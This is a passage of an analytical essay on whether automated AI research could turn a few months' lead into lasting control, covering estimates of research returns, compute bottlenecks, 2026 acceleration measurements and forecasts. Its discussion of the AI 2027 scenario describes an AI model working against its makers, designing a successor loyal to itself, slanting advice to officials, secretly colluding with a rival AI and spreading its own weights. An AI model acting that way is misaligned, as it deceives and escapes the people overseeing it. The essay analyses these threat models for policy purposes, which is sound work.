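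Christiano answered the argument from chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution had not been selecting them for science or technology. Once it began to favour the abilities these require, easy gains were available. AI developers have been selecting for usefulness all along, so they should already have made most of the easy gains. This fits AI Impacts' finding that progress tends to be smoother on measures close to people's real goals. Christiano's argument is weaker for the early months of automated research, when developers might find easy gains that human researchers were too few or too slow to reach.

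Neither side had much data in 2018. By 2026 there were systems roughly like those Christiano described, which could do part of the work of AI research but not all of it.

### How much AI research AI now does

AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. By August, AI was completing a much smaller share of the company's research and development, 26%, with only high-level supervision. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in almost all of their technical work, but they don't give comparable percentages.

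If AI writes 80% of the code, research goes less than five times as fast, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI does four-fifths of it without any human effort. The researcher still has to do the other half of the job plus the remaining fifth of the coding, which adds up to 60% of the original time, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. If coding were only a quarter of the job, research would go 1.25 times as fast.

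The remaining work is shrinking, though. In 2023, AI could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds, while the best systems of 2026 complete some that take hours or days. Chan and colleagues also report that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than for the main programme. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that its experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

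Staff surveys suggest a larger effect, but they are hard to trust. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The first figure came from 30 of the heaviest users and the second from a different survey. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

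### Estimates of r

Even complete automation would lead to an intelligence explosion only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. When r is 1, software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The main estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort.

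The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest estimate, with a 90% interval from about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so progress in either field might fade instead of accelerating.

Chan and colleagues used the average of these results in their forecast of a tenfold pace, at which a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The forecast is sensitive to r. With their other assumptions unchanged, an r of 1.2 would lengthen the wait from a year and a half to nearly two and a half years, and an r of 1.9 would shorten it to about six months.

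Another problem with the average is that it puts λ, the effect of extra researchers, at 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them as well as the ratio. If both were half as large, r would stay the same, but the pace of research would take about twice as long to rise tenfold.

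Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't count papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general improved about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, to match its estimated share of research spending, yields

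$$r=\frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3+0.33\times 0.85}\approx 0.96$$

This is just below the threshold, but the method probably underestimates r because it counts only OpenAI's effort. The company also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower the growth rate of total effort and so raise r.

Other errors could mean that estimates of r are too high. Software and computing power grew together over the whole period, and some software advances work well only on large models. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to buying chips. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates ignore most improvements made after a model's initial training, so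 they could be too low. Overall, r seems somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, before allowing for anything that might slow the loop down.

### What could slow the loop down

Computing power is the most serious obstacle, because a million extra AI researchers add little if they are all waiting for chips to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, but it also treats computing power as one of the main obstacles.

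Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. In one, labour and chips are substitutes, so more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The other assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that version, labour and chips are strong complements, so a shortage of chips limits progress however many AI researchers there are.

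Nobody yet knows which version is closer to the truth. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and better predictions would save a lot of computing power. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. The leading developers have the staff and chips to run this experiment.

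Even a middle case, in which labour can partly replace chips, would prevent an explosion. If chips have the weight that Ho and Whitfill give them, every estimate of r falls by two-thirds, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63. Automation would still speed up progress, because developers keep buying chips and can run more AI researchers on them. If computing power kept growing as fast as OpenAI's did, and r before the correction were 0.96, progress would settle at about 1.65 times its old pace. That would be a large change for the industry, but it would not turn a three-month lead into a ninefold edge.

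Data matters less for AI research than for many other fields. At current rates, internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Developers have partly got around this shortage in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded. Much of AI research can work the same way, since an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Biology, by contrast, often requires waiting for cells or patients. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce AI that is superhuman at programming long before it is superhuman at medicine. Superhuman programming could still be enough to give one developer control over further AI progress.

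Some parts of research may also take longer to automate than others. If AI does 99% of research and humans do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most 100 times as fast. If AI does 90%, the limit is ten times. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this kind of bottleneck. But they know of no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

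There is no direct evidence either way about slow processes, chiefly long training runs. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and better methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in August 2026 so that software improvements took effect only after a training run had applied them. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum of six months between AI that can do all of a developer's coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. He did this to allow for delays that the model had missed.

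### Did AI progress break its trend in 2026?

Software efficiency and r are hard to measure, so it makes sense to check whether AI is improving faster. One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. It used to double about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, according to Chan and colleagues, and extrapolating this suggests that AI will complete research projects several months long by mid-2028. The new models of early 2026 stayed close to the faster trend, so on this measure progress sped up two years before they came out.

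Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally in February 2026, scored above the company's long-term trend. But one unusually good model could result from an unusually large training run, and later models could fall back towards the trend.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times the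 earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

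By AI Impacts' measure, this isn't close to a discontinuity. Roughly two years of progress at the old rate took one year, so Anthropic ended up less than a year ahead of its own earlier trend. But if its rivals had stayed on the old trend, a lead of a few months would have grown to more than a year.

They probably didn't stay on it. When METR included models from all developers, it got an acceleration of 1.4 times. The figure might be lower because Anthropic was pulling away from the rest. METR's two less dramatic explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Different ways of analysing Anthropic's own results gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

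Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Still, METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there had been redactions. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

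Revenue is a rough external check on whether AI is accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up. Revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI itself is accelerating, though it does show Anthropic gaining on OpenAI.

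A faster pace also doesn't show whether r is above 1. Automating part of the work speeds up research at first whatever r is, just as hiring thousands of good researchers would. The value of r matters later, when good ideas become harder to find. A year of data from one company can't show whether the speed-up will last, especially since automation was rising quickly during that year. Chan and colleagues, writing before METR's report, judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably getting close.

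### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in the past year. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for it.

In August, the group based this forecast partly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20 times. He expected the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If each doubling took 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys imply, the date would move to late 2027. The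 group got similar dates by extrapolating company revenue and METR's time horizons. It also estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its intelligence-explosion scenario from the year before.

METR's report changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that if AI caused 80% of a roughly twofold acceleration, AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They would call an AI researcher superhuman if, roughly, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and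 no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts describe a steep acceleration, with no single discovery that puts one developer far ahead overnight. Most of the group's simpler methods extend recent trends and give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The main model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. That median moves later when the forecasters also require that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May.

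The forecasts depend heavily on the 1.7 figure. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were closer to 1.3 times or to 3 times. If AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, its contribution would be about 1.24 times in the first case and 2.6 times in the second.

Christiano has also become more worried about the near future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. This is compatible with his 2018 view that continuous progress would become extremely fast. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain. They can reasonably point out that the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts moved a long way in less than three months, largely because of one heavily redacted report on one company.

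## Which details decide whether a lead becomes lasting control?

Even if AI progress keeps accelerating, a lead becomes lasting control only if the leader stays ahead long enough to do something its rivals can't undo, such as disabling their computers or making a government depend on its AI. How long it stays ahead depends on where its advance came from, how well it guards the advance and how close its rivals are. How long it needs depends on what its AI is good at, how soon governments react and how much it has to build. A month might be enough for a cyberattack, but building an industrial empire would take longer.

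### Ideas, chips and secrets

Ideas in AI spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model with open weights, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Matching o1's performance took longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, 11 months after o1-preview came out, open models still hadn't caught up with o1 on the tasks the paper compared.

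A rival that knows how a system works still needs chips to train its own version and run copies of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A lead in chips can shrink too, because the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate about 60% of all capacity is less than a year old. A rival could therefore overtake the leader by outspending it for a year or two, whereas a leaked idea can help a rival within days.

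So advances that come from ideas tend to spread influence, while those that need scarce chips tend to concentrate it. Many advances combine the two, such as a training method that works only on an enormous cluster of chips. If such a method leaks, it mostly helps the few companies that own clusters that large.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through an intelligence explosion. Much of the plot depends on China nearly catching up in ideas but not in chips. China steals one of OpenBrain's models and learns further secrets from a spy, and by August 2027 its leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. But China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent's AI speeds up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo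 and colleagues guessed these speedups, but the national shares of computing power they chose in early 2025 are close to the real ones that Bogaart and colleagues report.

Secrecy matters most when the advance is an idea. A trained model is a very large file, and OpenBrain closes the fast internet connections out of its data centres so that copying its best model would take more than three months. Its research secrets are much harder to protect, because employees can explain many of them in conversation, and they go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies. OpenBrain introduces security clearances, and the government eventually taps employees' phones and catches the last spy. By November, DeepCent has gone from two months behind OpenBrain to three.

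The same measures keep out people who might object. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press. It had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it doesn't count internal use as deployment, so the British know nothing about its best systems. Tight security therefore helps concentrate influence even if no rival is close enough to use the secrets.

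### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of diffusion, because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

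The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Other well-known open models were also a few months behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

The followers may be more than three months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests probably better predict how models would do on new problems. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own general index in early 2026.

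The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of March and April. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A follower can therefore be fairly close in general but much further behind in one of the abilities most useful for taking control.

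The leading closed developers are closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on the general index, and Google's best scored 166. The average open-weight gap of four months corresponded to eight points, so Google's three-point gap is very roughly six weeks. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which by the same rough conversion was two and a half months ahead of October's best models.

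Close rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader pauses, makes a bad bet or loses a few important researchers, a rival can overtake it. But close competition also gives each developer a stronger reason to cut corners, and a government that wants one national champion can end that competition by merging the developers.

### Why a three-month lag may protect nobody

At today's pace, an organisation that uses AI three months out of date is at a modest disadvantage. But if research goes ten times as fast, three months contain two and a half years of progress at the old rate. At the 25-fold pace of *AI 2027*, they contain more than six years. Six years before the end of 2026, the most advanced language model was GPT-3, which could write a plausible paragraph but was useless for most of the work that AI now does. (Part of the improvement since then came from using more chips, which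 a faster pace of research would not supply.)

The published gaps also depend on companies continuing to release their models. Raschka points out that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader kept its best systems for internal use, open models would catch up with the best public closed model, and the measured gap would shrink while the real one grew. Followers would also have no finished product to study.

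An equivalent model can also arrive too late. Suppose a company uses a new model to break into its rivals' systems, or to become the only supplier of a government's cyber defences. An equally good open-weight model released three months later wouldn't reverse either. Most people also couldn't run thousands of copies of it, because they don't have the chips.

A short lag matters less where second-best AI gives adequate protection. For example, it can do so when a defender has enough of it to find nearly all the security holes in the defender's own software.

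### Which abilities arrive first

Cyber abilities appear to be arriving first. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical security holes that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Security teams were strained, but he thought their rush to repair software looked like the system working.

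A model that trails the leaders can still do damage. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the most advanced closed models in cybersecurity by the time of a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe. It still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. So the ability to do damage is spreading to people with little money. This doesn't give them control over anyone, but it deepens the dependence on leading developers that Cotra describes.

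Gaining control through persuasion would also require few factories. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she worries less about robot armies than about organisations using AI to turn the public against their opponents, or to make clever deals with people who could otherwise stop them. In *AI 2027*, officials come to rely on an AI because it gives them excellent advice, and it gradually slants that advice. Persuasion is hard to resist if its targets don't notice it. However, the evidence that persuasion could bring lasting control comes mostly from scenarios, and rivals with equally persuasive AI might cancel out one another's influence.

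New weapons can concentrate influence or spread it, depending on how hard they are to make. Drones and missiles require factories and testing ranges, so they favour states that already have armies. Biological weapons might need only a small laboratory. In *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator retrains one of OpenBrain's models on public biological data, and the model becomes alarmingly good at telling amateurs how to build a bioweapon. A small group could use such a weapon to kill or threaten people but would find it hard to govern them. The response might affect influence more than the weapon itself, because a government that fears engineered viruses has a good reason to keep powerful models in very few hands.

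If AI transformed industry before it transformed cyberattack or persuasion, influence would probably stay more spread out. Factories are visible and need land, electricity, permits and, at first, human workers, so other people would have time to bargain, copy or object. *AI 2027* has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, but its robot economy takes another year to produce a million robots a month. At present, AI's cyber abilities are well ahead of robotics, which is the less fortunate order.

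### How soon governments notice

Governments already know that AI matters. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told other leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". But it is harder for governments to know how far ahead a company is internally than to know that there is a race.

In *AI 2027*, officials pay little attention while AI makes research only two or three times as fast, because they can think of it as a good personal assistant. OpenBrain's American rivals ask for regulation in July 2027, when they realise they can no longer compete, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support. In August, with research running at about 25 times its normal speed, the White House comes to understand what is happening. If the scenario is right about how officials think, a government could dismiss the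 1.7-fold speed-up estimated for Anthropic in late 2026.

A government that acts early has more choices, because the leading company still depends on it and the company's rivals are close enough to be useful competitors. But early action can concentrate influence as well as spread it. A government that mainly wants to beat another country has reasons to merge its AI companies, guard their secrets and give the combined project all the chips.

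A government more worried about the speed of progress might try to slow it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, so that the final stage of development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Several companies in several countries would keep working, which according to the plan would reduce the concentration of power as well as other dangers. The slower pace would at least keep the advantage from a three-month lead small.

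Barnett doubts this approach, arguing that strict central control over everybody's AI is an odd way to prevent one central authority from dominating the world. Whoever enforces a slowdown must be able to inspect data centres and shut them down, and could use those powers for other purposes. Two governments that inspect each other would be less dangerous than one that inspects everybody, but both would still gain power over their own citizens and companies.

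### The case that nobody gets lasting control

Robin Hanson doubts that there would be a single winner because he thinks innovation mostly consists of many small improvements spread over many firms, which buy, copy and adapt one another's work. Each firm invents only a small part of what it uses, so it can't get far ahead of the others. Much of AI's history fits this description. The leading developers train similar kinds of models on similar chips and have stayed within months of one another.

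With automated research, one firm could make all those small improvements itself. A company that can run the equivalent of 20 million researchers has something like an industry of its own, and it doesn't have to publish or sell anything. Hanson's argument still applies to whatever a company can't produce with computing alone, including the data centres it needs. So it is a good reason to doubt that one company would soon dominate manufacturing, but a weaker reason to expect rivals to keep up in software.

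Barnett objects that in most areas of life, power is unequal but nobody has nearly all of it. Whether we look at wealth among individuals, military and economic power among countries, or revenue among businesses, one of them rarely holds more than 80% of the total. Barnett made this point about AI systems that might take over the world, but it applies just as well to the companies that own them. Without specific evidence to the contrary, we should expect several strong competitors.

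Nvidia's share of the AI chip market and TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking are already exceptions. Neither company rules the world, because both depend on customers, suppliers and governments, which supports Barnett's broader view. But a company with a similar share of the best AI would dominate something more general than chips, since the same systems could do research, write propaganda, plan military operations and run businesses. The comparison between species is less comfortable, because humans have almost all the power on Earth, and other animals' greater numbers or strength has not helped them much.

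Barnett also argues that taking over is usually a bad deal, because war is wasteful and risky, and even a very strong party can often do better by trading and obeying the law. This is persuasive when the strong party expects to stay strong, but a developer that expects to lose a large advantage within three months may feel that it has to use it immediately or never. Rapid diffusion is good for the balance of power in the long run, but it can make the short period before the capability spreads more dangerous.

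Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In their example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right about both, a technical lead would turn into power slowly, and other people would have good AI in the meantime.

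Slow institutions can concentrate power, though, by delaying most people's use of AI while a few already use it heavily. A developer can use AI in its own research without first convincing a hospital, a regulator or a customer. Legislatures, courts and regulators also respond slowly, which helps whoever is moving fastest. Hadshar expects that even without a huge intelligence explosion, gaps in capability and delays in deployment would give a few organisations much larger AI workforces than anyone else has.

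*AI 2027* gives an extreme example. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control of their future, although the robot economy is still tiny at that point. The time needed to build factories doesn't prevent the loss of control, because officials already trust the AI and help it build them. One can reasonably doubt that governments would hand over so much so quickly. But the main bottleneck in this story is the time it takes to win the trust of a few hundred powerful people, which could be much shorter than a clinical trial.

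Kapoor and colleagues' second argument is harder to answer. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and in the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If AI continues to fail at this, developers can't fully automate their research. Progress would still be fast, but the feedback loop that widens a small lead might never start. However, these results cover only the models tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

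### One race with three outcomes

Imagine three developers spaced three months apart. They have equal numbers of chips, and their progress follows the earlier example in which r is 1.5. Two years after the leader automates its research, its systems are 2.4 times as efficient as the runner-up's and 4.8 times as efficient as the third developer's. The leader's AI then discovers a training method that multiplies the efficiency of the leader's systems by ten.

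If an employee leaks the method, suppose both rivals are using it within a month. If the leader keeps it secret, suppose the runner-up discovers it independently on reaching the same stage three months later. The table shows the leader's edge over the runner-up in both cases. It doesn't count how much the new method would speed up later research, which would widen the gaps.

| Time since the discovery | Leader's edge if the method leaks | Leader's edge if it stays secret |
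|---|---|---|
| First day | 24 times | 24 times |
| Just before one month | 27 times | 27 times |
| Two months | 3.0 times | 30 times |
| Just before three months | 3.5 times | 35 times |
| Four months | 4.4 times | 4.4 times |

By the fourth month the two cases look identical. Guarding the secret gives the leader two extra months with an enormous advantage. Whether this matters depends on what the leader can do in that time.

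Suppose the leader could prepare a decisive cyberattack in three months, and each of its two rivals needs one month to protect itself after getting the new method. If the method leaks to both rivals after one month, they are safe after two, and the attack comes too late. Influence remains with three developers and the governments that have authority over them. This is still a small group, but its members must compete for customers and staff, and each can expose or resist the others.

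If the method stays secret, the attack is ready at three months and the runner-up's defence would be ready at four, so the leader can take control if it is willing to. An attack that took five months to prepare would fail even with perfect secrecy. If the leader holds back, its advantage over the runner-up falls from 35 times to 3.5 times as soon as the runner-up makes the same discovery.

Now suppose the government intervenes a year earlier, when the leader's systems are only 1.5 times as efficient as the runner-up's. It could limit how fast all three developers advance, so that progress continues but stops accelerating. The leader's systems would stay about 1.5 times as efficient for as long as the limit held. The government would gain a lot of influence over AI, but all three developers would survive, and a later discovery would happen under inspection.

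The same government could instead merge the three developers to stay ahead of a foreign rival. In the simple version of the model, where research speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, the merged project would advance about three times as fast as the leader did alone. No domestic competitor would be left to hire its unhappy staff, offer customers an alternative or check its claims. Early intervention can therefore produce either the least or the most concentrated result in this example, depending on whether the government wants to slow the race or win it.

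### The endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, after a whistleblower tells the press that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The government has set up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. In both endings, OpenBrain has the same secrets and the same two-month lead over its Chinese rival.

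In the race ending, power passes to the AIs. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor becomes the government's most trusted adviser. The committee keeps its formal authority but almost always accepts the AI's recommendations. The American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal, which their governments mistake for a peace agreement. In 2030, the resulting system kills nearly everyone. This resembles the guarded secret in the three-developer example, except that the leader cannot control what it has built.

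In the slowdown ending, power passes to the committee. The president uses emergency economic powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. This is the merger described in the three-developer example. According to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence aligned with senior officials and company leaders, who have "power over the fate of humanity". They use that power generously, in a way that is mostly good for the world, and release the AI to the public.

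Neither ending leaves several American developers in competition. One reason may be that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined OpenBrain's rivals starting three to nine months behind it. Those gaps are wider than the gaps between the leading companies in late 2026.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes this assumption by putting two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. The companies release powerful AI sooner because they need customers and investors. The public therefore learns earlier what AI can do, partly through a software error that kills four hospital patients, and the government responds more forcefully. The two rivals merge, and the president then makes OpenBrain sell them most of its computing power. Close competition changes which company wins, but the United States still ends up with one dominant project in November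 2027, the same month as in the slowdown ending.

The scenario also describes what happens when a powerful model escapes. Agent-4 arranges for its own weights to appear all over the internet, and more than a dozen countries start to use it. They know the United States will soon overtake them because it has far more chips, but they can cause enough trouble in the meantime to get a treaty. The United States offers its closest allies limited votes on its oversight committee and gives other cooperating countries access to some of its computing power. In the end, the United States leads a world government on Earth, and two AIs with goals of their own get three-quarters of the resources in space. The spread of the weights gives other countries some bargaining power, though much less than it gives the AIs.

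These stories draw on tabletop exercises, in which people play companies, governments and AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues held about 25 of them before publishing *AI 2027*. Commenting on the later scenario, Kokotajlo wrote that months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty seemed too fast and too optimistic, but that similar things happened "quite often" in the group's exercises. This is only weak evidence about which conditions matter most, because there is no count of the outcomes and no comparison between games with close rivals and games with distant ones. Games that changed one condition at a time, such as the size of the lead or whether secrets could leak, would be more informative.

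## Would gradual progress leave most people with more say?

Gradual progress would do less to keep influence spread out than people who worry about a sudden jump often assume. It does make it harder for one developer to leave the others behind, because rivals have time to catch up, but competition among a few developers does little for everyone else. Most people have some influence because governments and companies need their work, and AI could take over that work one job at a time, without any jump.

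### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Six years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project might become able to take over the world even if progress was gradual. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He concluded that during the real Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead would have been enough for a country to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. The comparison is a little unfair, since a 1939 army would soon have run short of fuel in 1910. If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years become somewhere between three years and four months, and leads of that length are fairly common in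 technology.

No country got 30 years ahead in the nineteenth century, Kokotajlo argued, because whole economies leak knowledge. Britain tried to keep its new machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. A company has fewer people to watch and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. Leaks and spying also depend on people, so he didn't expect them to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

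In January 2021 he withdrew the argument, explaining in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a rival gains 100 important ideas a year, and the leader has 100 secret ideas that the rival lacks, which puts it one year ahead. Suppose also that the leader would need a 30-year lead, or 3,000 secret ideas, to dominate the world. If everybody's research then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the leader's 100 in about five weeks. The lead needed for dominance shrinks to three years, but that is still 3,000 ideas. The leader therefore still needs 30 times as many secrets as it has.

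Kokotajlo compared two developers to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if each developer relies entirely on its own research. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the lead in time shrinks greatly.

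The earlier calculation, in which a three-month lead grew into a ninefold edge, left out research shared between developers. The chance of a single winner therefore depends on how much research is shared and how fast it goes. If automation lets a developer get most of its ideas in-house, much of Kokotajlo's original argument could hold again, at least for the software side of AI.

He kept parts of it. He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. He also guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

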